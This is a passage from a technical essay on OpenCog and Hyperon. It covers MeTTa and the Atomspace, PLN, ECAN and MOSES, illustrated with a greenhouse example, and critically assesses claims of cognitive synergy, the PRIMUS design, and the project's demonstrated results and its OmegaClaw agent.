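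The interpreter does not store this query. To keep the rule, a program can use `add-atom`, one of the commands listed in MeTTa stdlib's *Atomspace Interaction*, a guide to the language's standard library:

```
!(add-atom &self
   (= (grandparent-of $z)
      (match &self
         (, (parent $x $y) (parent $y $z))
         $x)))
```

The command `!(grandparent-of Cara)` now returns Ann. If someone adds `(parent Eve Bob)`, it returns both Ann and Eve, without any change to the rule.

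Suppose the answer should also include the evidence. The program can remove the old rule and store a new one:

```
!(remove-atom &self
   (= (grandparent-of $z)
      (match &self
         (, (parent $x $y) (parent $y $z))
         $x)))
!(add-atom &self
   (= (grandparent-of $z)
      (match &self
         (, (parent $x $y) (parent $y $z))
         ($x because (parent $x $y) (parent $y $z)))))
```

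With the original two facts, the same command now returns `(Ann because (parent Ann Bob) (parent Bob Cara))`. If the program had not removed the old rule, MeTTa would return both forms of the answer.

A programmer wrote both versions in this example, but another stored program could have written the new rule, since the rule is an Atom. MeTTa makes such changes easy, but the reasoning and learning algorithms that use it have to determine whether a change is an improvement.

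Pattern matching can also return conclusions that don't follow from what is stored. In another of Potapov's examples, the store contains only the rule that humans are mortal. A query about Socrates still returns the conclusion that he is mortal, because it applies the rule without checking that he is human. Programmers who want the premise checked have to include it in the query, as Potapov does in a later example about Plato.

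### The limits of self-inspection

One reason Potapov gives for writing as much of Hyperon as possible in MeTTa is that the system can then inspect itself. If the reasoning rules were in Python, he argues, they would not be knowledge that the system could reason about. But some of the system has to be in another language. For example, the `match` command is a grounded atom, so a MeTTa program can use it but cannot look up its definition.

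Adam Vandervorst, one of MeTTa's developers, describes a problem this caused. A programmer had used the comma as a symbol for a pair. The developers later changed `match` so that a comma meant "both of these patterns", as in the grandparent query, and the programmer's code stopped working. Searching the Atomspace could not have revealed the conflict, because the new meaning was defined in code outside it.

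TrueAGI has made some of this machinery accessible from MeTTa by writing the MeTTa interpreter in a smaller language called minimal MeTTa. But it says the interpreter for minimal MeTTa can't be written in pure MeTTa. A Hyperon system can rewrite its stored rules, so it would only have to edit Rust code, like any other programming agent, to change the lowest level of its machinery.

Potapov's argument about Python is also weaker than it was in 2023, because LLMs can now read, explain and rewrite Python programs, as Astra did with its models of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Searching with MeTTa is still more exact, since a pattern search finds every stored rule of a given form, while an LLM might miss one. But conventional programming tools can search the structure of Python code in a similar way, so MeTTa's advantage over Python is smaller than Potapov suggests.

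### Making the store large and fast

Because OpenCog uses search for everything, the speed of the store is critical. With a million parent facts and no index, the grandparent query would search all million facts once for each match to its first pattern, which takes a trillion comparisons. An index that leads straight to a given person's children reduces this to about a million lookups. Vandervorst warns that even with an index, MeTTa repeats the second search for every result of the first unless an extra compilation step combines the two searches.

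Hyperon has two main approaches to this problem. One is the distributed Atomspace, designed by André Senna, which spreads the knowledge over several computers. Senna found that no single database had every kind of index he needed, so his system uses more than one and sends each request to the database that suits it. In the prototype, Redis handled the connections between Atoms, and MongoDB handled searches by name or property. Databases normally keep recently used data, or data stored near it, in fast memory. Senna says this works badly for the Atomspace, because what an algorithm will use next depends on how Atoms are connected. His design instead lets programs specify patterns for the Atoms to keep in fast memory.

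By 2023 the prototype had run on five servers with 300 million Atoms. Senna called the response times for typical queries "encouraging" but gave no figures.

The second approach, MORK, keeps the Atoms in one computer's memory and stores expressions as paths through a tree. For example, `(parent Ann Bob)` and `(parent Ann Dan)` share a path through "parent" and "Ann", which is stored only once, and then separate. A search for Ann's children follows that path and reads the branches at its end, without checking the entries for other parents. The same structure helps MORK find what two whole stores have in common.

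*A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon* says that MORK should be able to handle over a billion Atoms on a high-end workstation, and that it could make some uses "thousands to millions of times" faster. Both figures are targets, not measurements. The speed also comes with restrictions. The MORK wiki lists limits of 64 on the size of an expression, the size of a symbol and the number of times variables appear, so programmers have to break large problems into many small ones. If a store is too large for memory, MORK can read parts of it from disk as needed.

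Developers have published timings for running MeTTa programs, but not for searching a large store. *Mettamorph speedup*, by patham9, reports a November 2023 test of a program that calculates the factorial of 30, run on a 1.6 GHz dual-core Intel i5 processor. Over ten runs, the MeTTa interpreter took an average of 3.92 seconds. After a compiler translated the program into another language, Scheme, it took 0.017 seconds, making it about 228 times faster. The speedup is large mostly because the interpreter was slow, spending over a tenth of a second on each of the roughly 30 multiplications the calculation needs.

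The same is probably true of a newer system, PeTTa, which translates MeTTa into Prolog, a logic programming language from the 1970s. Hammer says in *MeTTa language transpiler* that PeTTa is on average at least 500 times faster than Hyperon's main experimental interpreter, but he doesn't give the test conditions. He also says the interpreter lacks most optimisations.

PeTTa makes MeTTa more practical, but it is unclear how much a new language adds if Prolog can do so much of what MeTTa needs. In the 1990s, Goertzel concluded that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because some had spent most of their careers doing so. He made an exception for MeTTa because his team had already built prototypes in other languages and knew what they needed.

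### Neural networks as spaces

Hyperon can also treat a neural network as a "space" that accepts the same kind of query as the Atomspace. Software around the network translates the query into suitable input and turns the output back into Atoms. For the query `(capital France $x)`, the software might send an LLM the question "What is the capital of France?" and return `(capital France Paris)`. MeTTa allows this because a grounded atom can have its own matching procedure.

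Neural networks can also make the matching less rigid. Goertzel describes attaching a vector to a symbol, much as retrieval systems attach one to each passage of text. A query could then accept any Atom whose vector is close enough to the query's own. PeTTa already connects to LLMs and to FAISS, a library for finding similar vectors.

With a common interface, one program can take a list of countries from the Atomspace, get each capital from an LLM, and compare the answers with a database. But the LLM's answers are less reliable. An ordinary Atomspace returns every match it contains, and returns the same matches each time unless its contents change, whereas an LLM may omit matches, invent others, or give a different answer when the question is reworded. A program also can't correct an LLM's knowledge by deleting one Atom, and the common interface doesn't make the network easier to inspect.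 It would therefore be safer for a system to record which answers came from the LLM and give them a lower truth value until it had checked them.

### Reasons to keep knowledge explicit

An explicit store avoids catastrophic forgetting because adding a fact leaves the other facts unchanged. Queries can use the new fact immediately. If an entry in the Atomspace turns out to be wrong, a person or program can find and remove it.

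Explicit rules also combine with new facts without further training. The grandparent rule works for any family, even one with names nobody has used before. Lake and Baroni's early networks lacked this ability and could not combine "jump" with familiar instructions, although later networks have some of it.

The store can also show the evidence for an answer, as the second grandparent rule did, but only if a program records it. Suppose the system had saved `(grandparent Ann Cara)` as a separate fact and someone later deleted `(parent Bob Cara)`. The conclusion would remain without support unless the system had recorded what it depended on. Even a complete record only traces a conclusion to its original source, which may be wrong.

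Ordinary databases already provide many of these benefits, and an LLM can use a database as a tool. The Atomspace is more unusual in that it stores rules and programs in the same searchable form as facts. These are good reasons to give an AI system an explicit store, but the system may not have to be built around one, and text files and databases may be enough.

Goertzel could now test this on OmegaClaw, a chat agent he describes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. It is modelled on the existing agent software OpenClaw, but its basic design is rewritten in MeTTa and it uses the Atomspace as its working and long-term memory. Researchers could compare it with a copy that kept text notes instead.

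### Where the symbols get their meaning

If a programmer replaced "parent" with "blorp" throughout the grandparent program, it would work the same way. The program contains nothing about birth, childhood or families, and only the people who read it connect the word with real parents. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

Hyperon tries to address this by connecting symbols to perception and action through grounded atoms and neural networks. For example, a network that recognises Ann's face could be linked to the symbol `Ann`. This is plausible for people and objects, but a camera cannot simply detect that someone is a parent, let alone that a law is unjust. Such concepts get much of their meaning from their connections with other concepts. An LLM learns many of these connections from how people use words, while the Atomspace contains only those that people or programs have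 added.

Someone therefore has to supply a great many entries. Goertzel has thought since his youth that it would be "absurd" to write all of human knowledge into a machine by hand, and he wants Hyperon to learn most of it. Potapov says one of the project's two main challenges is to scale its knowledge to at least the amount of information LLMs take in. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly 5,000 for each Atom in Senna's prototype. The units are not equivalent, since one Atom might summarise a fact that appears in thousands of documents, but the difference gives an idea of the size of the task. An LLM could turn documents into Atoms quickly, but its mistakes would enter the store too.

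Potapov's other challenge is brittleness, which means that symbolic systems tend to fail when a situation differs slightly from what their designers expected. If someone enters `(mother Ann Bob)` instead of `(parent Ann Bob)`, the grandparent rule will miss it. Adding a rule that mothers are parents fixes this case, but people also speak of stepmothers, surrogate mothers and necessity as the mother of invention. Matching by similarity would catch more of these variations but could introduce new errors. The vector for "mother" is likely to be close to the vectors for both "parent" and "father", so a query loose enough to accept the right word may also accept a wrong one.

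Potapov hopes that Hyperon will learn representations that are less brittle than today's symbols and more structured than those inside neural networks. He says that choosing the best way to combine the two is a challenge.

Neural networks can learn useful representations without an Atomspace. Llama3-70B developed something like variables during ordinary training, and in Sutton's account of AI's history, methods that learn their own representations tend to overtake methods that use hand-designed ones. The project's best reply is that MeTTa does not require a particular logic or a fixed set of concepts. Goertzel describes it as a language in which learning algorithms can develop more specific representations. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that OpenCog's designers have decided in advance how a mind should represent the world. But the Atomspace can then be only as good as the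 algorithms that fill it, and those algorithms have to find useful abstractions in the same disorderly data that LLMs already learn from.

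## How OpenCog reasons, learns programs and directs attention

OpenCog's design relies mainly on three algorithms to add to the Atomspace and use its contents. Probabilistic logic networks (PLN) draw conclusions from uncertain statements. MOSES searches for small programs that fit data. Economic attention networks (ECAN) select which Atoms the other algorithms should process. An imaginary greenhouse with 1,000 trays of plants can illustrate all three.

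### Reasoning with uncertain statements

The truth value that PLN gives a statement consists of a strength, which is the estimated probability, and a confidence, which measures the evidence. For "trays in a draught wilt", the strength is the estimated share of draughty trays that wilt. A simple formula for confidence is

c = n/(n + k)

where n is the number of observations and k is a constant that sets how slowly confidence grows. If k is 10, ten observations give a confidence of 0.5, 90 give 0.9 and 990 give 0.99. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives this formula for NARS, a related system that the AI researcher Pei Wang developed. He says that PLN can define confidence in several ways, for example by how wide a range of values the strength could plausibly have.

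PLN's basic step is deduction, which links two statements to get a third. Suppose that 80% of the trays near the greenhouse door are in a draught, and 90% of all trays in a draught wilt. PLN has to estimate how many of the trays near the door wilt. If A stands for trays near the door, B for trays in a draught and C for trays that wilt, the standard rule is

s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

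Here s_AB is the share of A that is also B, s_B is the share of all trays that are in a draught, and s_C is the share of all trays that wilt. Suppose s_B is 30% and s_C is 50%.

The first term covers the door trays that are in a draught and comes to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers the other 20% of door trays. Of the 500 trays that wilt, 270 are among the 300 in a draught, so the remaining 230 are among the 700 that are not. About 33% of the trays outside a draught therefore wilt, and 20% of 33% is 0.066. Adding the two terms gives an estimate of about 0.79.

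The rule assumes that among trays in a draught, those near the door are as likely to wilt as the others, and that the same holds among trays out of a draught. Suppose instead that all 25 trays near the door hold cacti, which never wilt. Every figure in the calculation can still be correct, because the 20 cactus trays in a draught may be among the 30 trays in a draught that don't wilt. The true answer is then 0%, not 79%. If the trays near the door held delicate seedlings, it could be 100%.

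PLN can assign a high confidence to this badly wrong conclusion. In a simple version of the rule, the confidence of the conclusion is the product of the confidences of the two premises. If the gardener has counted every tray, both are close to 1, so their product is also close to 1.

Goertzel calls the independence assumption crude and offers an alternative rule. It treats concepts as circles in a space of features and divides s_AB·s_BC by the smaller of 1 and s_AB + s_BC. This gives 0.72 for the door trays, which doesn't correct the error with the cacti either. To correct it, PLN would need information about the door trays themselves or about what grows in them.

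The rule also needs s_B and s_C, which depend on the context. Goertzel points out that cats are more common than hydrogen atoms in everyday human life but less common in cosmic physics. He expects an advanced system to infer most of these background figures instead of observing them, so errors in them could spread to many conclusions.

### How far PLN can generalise

Deduction mostly applies what the system already knows. PLN also has a rule for induction, which extends a finding from one group to a larger one. Suppose that every orchid is tropical and needs shade, and that orchids fill 1% of the trays, tropical plants 10%, and plants that need shade 20%. To estimate how many tropical plants need shade, PLN first uses Bayes' rule to calculate from these figures that 10% of tropical plants are orchids. It then applies the deduction rule and gets about 27%.

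PLN sensibly raises its estimate for tropical plants from 20% to 27% based on the orchids, without concluding that all tropical plants are like orchids. But it has only reasoned from one familiar category to another, and this calculation is no better than the one about the door at detecting hidden differences.

The system can use shared properties to reason about something it has hardly seen. *Intensional Inheritance Between Concepts* (Goertzel, 2025) measures how much information we gain about whether something belongs to one concept from knowing that it belongs to another. In the simplest case, where the properties don't overlap with one another, the formula reduces to k/n, where n is the number of properties that define the first concept and k is the number of those that the second shares. Suppose the store defines an aloe by four properties, and three of them (storing water, having thick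 skin and growing slowly) also belong to cacti. The formula gives 0.75, so the system might expect a newly arrived aloe to survive in a draught as a cactus does.

If someone adds three more properties of aloes that cacti lack, such as the shape of their flowers, the figure falls to 3/7, or 43%. Flower shape has nothing to do with surviving droughts, but the formula counts it anyway. Real properties also overlap, which makes the full calculation more complicated, though it still depends on the list. The hard part of generalising is working out which similarities matter, and PLN needs other knowledge to do that.

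PLN also has to choose which statements to combine. If there are 100 possible steps at each of six stages, there are 100^6 = 10^12 chains of reasoning. A computer that checked a million chains a second would need more than 11 days to check them all. With ten stages, it would need about three million years. Exact rules of inference are therefore little use without a good way to choose which steps to try.

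### Directing attention

OpenCog addresses this problem with ECAN. Each Atom has a short-term importance, which affects how much processing it gets, and a long-term importance, which affects whether it stays in fast memory. ECAN treats both as currencies. An Atom earns wages when it helps the system achieve something and pays rent for the attention it receives. It also passes some of its short-term importance to linked Atoms, which OpenCog calls spreading.

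*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes the Atoms with the highest short-term importance as the attentional focus, OpenCog's working memory. Suppose an Atom needs a score of at least 50 to be in the focus, and the gardener asks why some plants are wilting. The Atom for "draught" might go through these changes:

| Event | Short-term importance of "draught" |
|---|---|
| Before the question | 20 |
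| "Wilting" becomes important and passes on 40 | 60 |
| PLN uses "draught" in a successful explanation, which earns a wage of 15 | 75 |
| It pays rent of 5 | 70 |
| It goes unused for five more cycles and pays 5 each time | 45 |

At 60, "draught" enters the focus, so PLN is more likely to choose it as a premise. After five idle cycles it drops out. Its success also gave it some long-term importance, which helps keep it in memory for the next question about wilting. An Atom with little long-term importance may be removed from memory.

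ECAN can also learn from experience by linking Atoms that are often important at the same time, so that attention to one later spreads to the other. If a group of Atoms is regularly active together, OpenCog can make a new Atom to represent the group. This may be a way to form new concepts, and the rest of the system can then reason about the group as a single thing.

If ECAN narrows the choice from 100 steps to five at each of six stages, PLN has 5^6 = 15,625 chains to check instead of a trillion. But PLN can find the right chain only if ECAN keeps the right step at every stage. If ECAN does so 90% of the time at each stage, it keeps the whole chain only 53% of the time (0.9^6). Keeping 20 steps per stage would be safer, but PLN would then have 64 million chains to check.

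*Patterns of Cognition* (2021) explains that dynamic programming could in principle find the best way to allocate attention, but would be "insanely expensive". The paper calls spreading a "crude but cheap approximation". Whether the approximation is good enough has to be tested, and the answer may differ between familiar and unfamiliar problems.

Suppose the plants are wilting because of a new floor cleaner. If the Atomspace has no link between cleaning products and plants, "floor cleaner" will receive no importance from the question, and PLN may never use it in an inference. Wages have a similar limitation because they go to Atoms that were useful before. When a long chain of reasoning succeeds, it is also hard to tell which of its many Atoms contributed. ECAN is therefore likely to work best when a new problem resembles old ones, but Goertzel wants AGI to handle unfamiliar problems.

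Sutton's objection to hand-designed minds applies to ECAN because people designed its system of rents, wages and spreading, whereas a transformer learns the parameters behind its attention during training. ECAN's defenders could answer that experience can tune the amounts and that the system learns many of the links.

### Learning small programs

PLN can only use rules that have been stored or derived. MOSES (meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search) tries to discover new ones by improving programs step by step. It starts with a very simple program and makes many variations by adding, removing or replacing parts. It scores each variation on the data, usually with a penalty for length, and uses the best ones as starting points for the next round. It can also keep statistics on which changes tend to occur together in good programs, so later rounds don't have to rely on random changes.

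Suppose the gardener has records of six kinds of tray:

| Draught | Dry soil | Cactus | Wilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |

MOSES might start with the program `draught`, which predicts that a plant will wilt if it is in a draught. This is right in four cases out of six. Changing the program to `draught or dry` still gets four right, but changing it to `draught and not cactus` gets five. Adding dry soil to that produces `(draught or dry) and not cactus`, which gets all six right.

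MOSES also simplifies the programs it produces. For instance, `draught or (draught and dry)` always gives the same answer as `draught`, so MOSES replaces it with `draught`. Without this step, it would waste time testing the same program written in different ways. Simplified programs also tend to be easier for a person to read and for PLN to use.

The final program predicts that an ordinary plant with both a draught and dry soil will wilt and that a cactus in the same conditions won't, though neither combination is in the records. These predictions are plausible, and MOSES reached them from only six examples. A program with a loop could handle inputs much longer than any in the data, which the small transformers in the letter experiments couldn't do.

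But the data don't prove that this program is right, because a rival program also fits all six records. The rival predicts that an ordinary plant wilts when it has exactly one of the two problems and survives when it has both. MOSES would score the first program higher because the rival takes more operations to write using "and", "or" and "not". If MOSES's language had a single operation for "exactly one of", the two programs would be equally long and get the same penalty for length.

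MOSES is also limited to the inputs it receives. If the records didn't show which plants were cacti, it could not discover that cacti are different. The number of possible programs grows quickly with program length. With ten choices for each part, there are 10^10 programs with ten parts and 10^20 with twenty.

Scoring guides the search only if partly correct programs score better than useless ones, and sometimes they don't. An extreme case is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. A program that ignores even one digit is right on exactly half of all strings, the same as guessing, so a program that uses 19 of 20 digits scores no better than one that uses none. MOSES therefore can't use the scores to tell which of these programs is closer to a solution. Most practical problems are less extreme, but large programs often present the same difficulty to some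 degree, because one wrong part can spoil the output.

### Short rules and weak rules

MOSES's preference for short programs is a version of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Bennett calls designs that rely on this principle "simp-maxing" and argues that they optimize for the wrong property. He prefers "w-maxing", which means choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, the one that rules out as little as possible.

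Suppose a shop sells ten kinds of plant container. Six have a hole in the bottom, including all three clay ones. The gardener's plants have survived in clay pots and died in glass jars without holes. The rules "use clay" and "use anything with a hole in the bottom" both fit this evidence. Bennett would choose the second, although it is longer, because it is weaker, meaning that it allows six kinds of container instead of three.

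The gardener could make the longer rule the shorter one by inventing a short word for "has a hole in the bottom", but that wouldn't change how many containers each rule allows. Bennett's main objection to simplicity is that the length of a description depends on the language, and nothing in the world favours one language over another. He accepts that simple rules often generalise well, and explains that in a system with a limited vocabulary, simple forms tend to express weaker constraints.

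*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) defines the weakness of a statement as the number of items in its extension, roughly the set of more complete descriptions compatible with it. The paper claims that no other criterion of this kind lets a system learn from fewer examples than weakness does, because a less restrictive rule remains correct in more of the wider tasks that the known examples might belong to.

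Bennett also tested the principle on binary arithmetic in a 2023 paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*. A program received some examples of addition or multiplication and had to choose a hypothesis that would also give the right answers for the remaining examples. The weakest hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

This supports the principle, but the range is wide, and the advantage at the lower end is small. A ratio can also make a result look more impressive than it is, since a 5% success rate is five times a 1% rate. Binary arithmetic is a tiny, exact domain in which a program can compare hypotheses directly. In medicine or physics, a system couldn't list every possibility, so it would need to estimate how much each hypothesis allows.

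The mathematical result also depends on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, which is not true of real tasks. If manufacturers usually treat plastic pots with something that harms plants, "use clay" is the better rule, even though it is more restrictive. Knowledge of what the world is usually like can justify a stronger hypothesis, and an LLM gets a great deal of that knowledge from pretraining.

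Goertzel has developed a broader version, which he calls quantale weakness. A quantale is a mathematical structure with one operation for combining values and another for aggregating the results. Goertzel and Lauritzen (2026), in *Prime Successor Irreducibility*, use it to measure how many distinctions a hypothesis fails to make. In the version for probabilities, the formula is

w(H) = Σ p(u)p(v)

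where the sum covers every pair of cases, u and v, that the hypothesis H treats as the same. If there are four equally common kinds of tray, a hypothesis that treats them all alike has a weakness of 1. One that sorts them into two pairs has a weakness of 1/2, and one that treats every kind differently has a weakness of 1/4. A system would look for the highest weakness among the hypotheses that fit its data.

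This version is more flexible than counting because it can give more weight to common or important cases, but it is not quite the criterion that Bennett tested. Goertzel and Lauritzen also relate one form of weakness to description length, which Bennett treats as a rival. They apply the idea to gaps between prime numbers, not to a learning system. Bennett's result is therefore not evidence that quantale weakness will help Hyperon to generalise.

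Weakness is the most direct attempt in this part of OpenCog's design to define how a system should generalize beyond its data. But it does not depend on an explicit store of knowledge, because a developer could try to build a preference for weakness into the training of a neural network.

### Cognitive synergy

The designers of PLN, ECAN and MOSES know that each has serious weaknesses, but they are optimistic mainly because of cognitive synergy. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes it as the ability of different learning processes to share their intermediate states and help each other when they get stuck. He thinks a high degree of general intelligence depends heavily on this when resources are limited. A computer with unlimited resources could search every possibility and would not need the help.

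A precise version of the hypothesis is that, with the same total computation, algorithms that work on a shared store will solve problems they could not solve separately, and will do better than algorithms that exchange only their finished answers.

The greenhouse example shows how this is supposed to work. PLN predicts that 79% of the trays near the door will wilt, but none of them do. PLN can't go further because it has no rule that explains the difference. The failed prediction makes the door trays important, and ECAN spreads this importance to their recorded properties. MOSES then only has to find a program that separates the draughty trays that wilt from those that don't, rather than explain wilting in general.

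MOSES finds that the survivors are cacti and stores `(draught or dry) and not cactus` as a rule, with a confidence based on the number of trays it has checked. PLN can now explain the result and combine the rule with other knowledge. If the Atomspace records that cacti survive because they store water, and that aloes also store water, PLN can infer that a new delivery of aloes will probably survive near the door. PLN needs the rule about cacti to reach this conclusion, which MOSES could not have learned from its records because they contained no aloes.

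PLN can also help MOSES. If PLN can show that the colour of a pot has no effect on wilting, MOSES can leave colour out of its search. Cutting the number of yes-or-no properties from 20 to ten reduces the possible combinations from about a million to 1,024.

Goertzel argues that a common format makes such exchanges easier. He describes inference, program learning, clustering and attention as versions of one procedure, in which the system selects items, combines them, evaluates the result and uses that evaluation to guide the next selection. PLN combines statements, for example, while MOSES combines pieces of program. A shared procedure could let developers reuse much of the same software and let one algorithm read another's partial results.

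A common description doesn't guarantee that the algorithms will help each other. They could also make each other worse by spreading mistakes that would stay contained in separate systems. If MOSES finds a rule that fits 50 trays by coincidence, PLN may use it in hundreds of conclusions, and ECAN may then reward the rule because PLN uses it so often.

An LLM with tools can already combine reasoning with writing and correcting programs, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Synergy between reasoning and program learning is therefore a good idea, but it may not require OpenCog's algorithms or a shared metagraph.

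A fair test of synergy would use a large set of problems that OpenCog's developers had not chosen, with a fixed amount of computation per problem. Suppose that out of 100 problems, PLN alone solves 30 and MOSES alone solves 25. When each gets half the computation and they exchange nothing, they solve 40 between them. If they solve 55 when they work together on a shared Atomspace, the 15 extra problems measure the synergy.

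The researchers should then run a version in which PLN and MOSES exchange only finished conclusions through an ordinary interface. If this version also solved 55, cooperation would be valuable but sharing intermediate states would not, which would weaken Goertzel's third claim. If it solved only 42, most of the gain would come from the shared store. An LLM with a code interpreter and the same budget would be a useful comparison, because the practical question is whether OpenCog's kind of cooperation is better than what developers already have.

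Goertzel calls his approach "more theoretically than experimentally driven". He acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had a theory of general intelligence that could guide design as precisely as aerodynamics guides aircraft design. Without such a theory, experiments like this one would be needed to show that the synergy between the algorithms is large enough to make up for their individual limits.

### What PRIMUS changes

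Goertzel and colleagues described CogPrime in 2023 as Hyperon's historical default model of how these algorithms should fit together. In late 2025, Goertzel released a white paper on a revised architecture called PRIMUS. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), a reposted news article, says PRIMUS keeps MOSES for evolving programs and ECAN for allocating attention, but organizes the system around two loops.

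The first loop pursues goals. In the greenhouse, it might try to keep the plants alive, choose to investigate the wilting and use PLN or MOSES to do so. The second, the ambient loop, runs in the background, looking for patterns and tidying the store without waiting for a question. It might detect that plants near the door need less water and save that for later. Both loops use the same Atomspace.

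The table gives the main additions as Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes* and MEXC describe them.

| Component | Purpose |
|---|---|
| MetaMo | Produces and manages the system's motives |
| SubRep | Breaks large tasks into smaller ones, and accepts a subgoal only with a certificate |
| WILLIAM | Compresses patterns and helps to steer attention |
| TransWeave | Governs the transfer of learning from one task to another |
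| QuantiMORK | Stores the numbers of a neural network inside the Atomspace's own structures |
| Quantale weakness | Guides several algorithms towards simpler or less restrictive choices |
| Geodesic effort | Measures how difficult a line of reasoning is |

According to Knowt, PLN has also changed and now uses factor graphs with quantale values attached. A factor graph is a network that connects uncertain quantities to the relationships between them. A graph of the greenhouse might connect draughts, soil, plant type and wilting, so evidence about any of them could change the estimates for the others. This combines several sources of evidence better than following one chain at a time. It could handle the cacti correctly if the graph included plant type, but would make the same mistake as before without that connection.

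Some of the other changes address gaps in the older design. ECAN's wages, for example, depend on the system's goals, so managing those goals better could improve its choices. A shared measure of effort could help the system decide when to stop reasoning and run MOSES instead. If QuantiMORK works, neural networks could learn inside the Atomspace instead of answering queries from outside it. Knowt mentions updates in the style of predictive coding, the alternative to backpropagation that Goertzel also backs elsewhere.

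The design also combines two principles that may conflict. WILLIAM searches for compact descriptions, while weakness, at least in Bennett's version, favours the least restrictive hypothesis even when it takes longer to describe. PRIMUS therefore needs a way to choose between hypotheses such as "use clay" and "use anything with a hole in the bottom" when the two criteria disagree. Mathematical measures can express this trade-off, but someone still has to set the balance or find a way for the system to learn it.

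TransWeave is the addition closest to what Goertzel means by general intelligence, because it is meant to carry learning from one task to another. Transfer can also do harm. A system that has learned to water wilting plants would damage plants that were wilting because their roots were waterlogged. To help with unfamiliar tasks, TransWeave has to recognise when an apparent similarity is misleading, the same problem PLN faced with the cacti and the aloes. Neither Knowt nor MEXC reports a test of how often TransWeave succeeds.

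## What OpenCog and Hyperon have been shown to do

OpenCog has been open source since 2008, so its developers have had many years to show what it can do. A May 2024 copy of OpenCog's list of its code repositories includes uses in several fields, labelled "side quests", but gives no results for any of them. Without results, a demonstration is hard to interpret, because the behaviour may come from a script, other software or the people who set it up.

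The table sets each use beside a comparison that could isolate OpenCog's contribution.

| Field | Use that OpenCog lists | A comparison that would isolate its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual agents | A chatbot in the form of a virtual dog that plays fetch | How many examples the dog needs to learn a new trick, against a simpler learning program |
| Robots | Work for Hanson Robotics, including the robots Eva and Sophia | The same robot with scripted replies only |
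| Genomics | Systems for MOZI and Rejuve.bio | Standard statistical software on the same data |
| Medicine | Predicting risk from clinicians' notes | A simple model that counts words |
| Finance | Systems for the company Aidiya | A market index over the same period, after costs |
| Language | Learn, a project that looks for structure in data, part of it inside the Link Grammar parser | Other programs that learn grammar from the same text |

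The robot Sophia is the best known of these and probably the weakest evidence, because her public appearances reveal little about OpenCog. Goertzel, who worked on her with David Hanson, says she ran several interesting AI subsystems but was less savvy and self-aware than she appeared. He says that he took great pains to explain this and that many people still misunderstood.

Genomics and clinicians' notes are more promising because researchers can check predictions against what happened to patients. But good predictions there would only show that some part of OpenCog is a useful statistical tool, a much smaller claim than Goertzel's. OpenCog lists the genomics software used by MOZI and Rejuve.bio among its "immature, incomplete, promising projects that haven't taken off yet".

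### Abandoned components and two groups of developers

The same list includes PLN, the attention system, MOSES, and the code for Eva and Sophia under abandoned and obsolete components. A port of MOSES to the Atomspace appears under immature projects. So by 2024 the older project had stopped maintaining the original versions of all three algorithms that were supposed to produce cognitive synergy.

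The label applies to old code, not to the methods, so it is less damaging than it sounds. For example, the Hyperon developers have their own version of PLN. The list also doesn't include the reasons work stopped, and a shortage of programmers would be enough to explain it.

The two groups now disagree about what was worth keeping. Goertzel and colleagues think the theory was broadly right but the software had to be replaced. They call Hyperon a "mostly from-the-ground-up rewrite/redesign" based on similar cognitive principles.

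The Classic developers, whose contact on the list is Linas Vepstas, kept the old software. They describe the old Atomspace as "active, stable and supported", offer paid support to businesses, and continue research on symbolic learning and on agents that take in data from outside. They have dropped much of the cognitive machinery, and have replaced the component that held attention values with one that routes data. The Hyperon developers kept the plan for the cognitive machinery but rebuilt the Atomspace. The split isn't complete, since the list includes an experiment in running Hyperon on the old Atomspace.

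### What the 2025 release contained

Hyperon's first public release came in November 2025, about 20 months after the team's target date. Mitchell (2025), in *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*, reports that it contained improved versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, plus a Python interface for quick prototyping. The project's own answer to *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?* also lists the Atomspace and MeTTa, and calls the result a shared "brain space".

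Goertzel told the press that the team now had "extremely fast and scalable" versions of both parts, but Mitchell's article gives no timings to support this. On a Hyperon forum that week, Sandra (2025) asked what the alpha covered. The reply said, more cautiously, that the framework "aims to deliver" fast and scalable versions of the Atomspace and of MeTTa's interpreters, and that it could not yet run on the test network of the alliance's new blockchain.

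The alpha was a set of tools for building an AGI system, so it would be unfair to expect it to pass tests of intelligence. For the same reason, its release was a software engineering milestone and not evidence that the tools would lead to an intelligent system.

### Agents built around a language model

In 2026 the project produced OmegaClaw, a persistent agent that people could talk to and that keeps working between messages. Goertzel says in *DeAI After Mythos* that it was earlier called MeTTaClaw and HyperClaw. Researchers from SingularityNET and BGI Labs are now planning OmegaHive, a group of OmegaClaw agents working together.

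*Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the alliance member Fetch.ai, describes the agent's control loop, which is about 200 lines of MeTTa. The loop passes each message to an LLM along with a list of skills, such as searching the web, running a command or consulting the agent's memory. Two of the skills are formal reasoning engines, PLN and a version of NAL, Pei Wang's logic. According to the guide, the LLM directs both engines.

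That makes OmegaClaw awkward for Goertzel's argument, because it seems to be one of the LLM-led systems he expected to fall short. He told Shapira that standard LLMs currently limit it, and he hopes to replace part of their training with predictive coding. The HyperClaw design of February 2026 would also move some coordination out of the LLM. According to Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a summary of a talk, rules written in MeTTa would determine which module gets attention.

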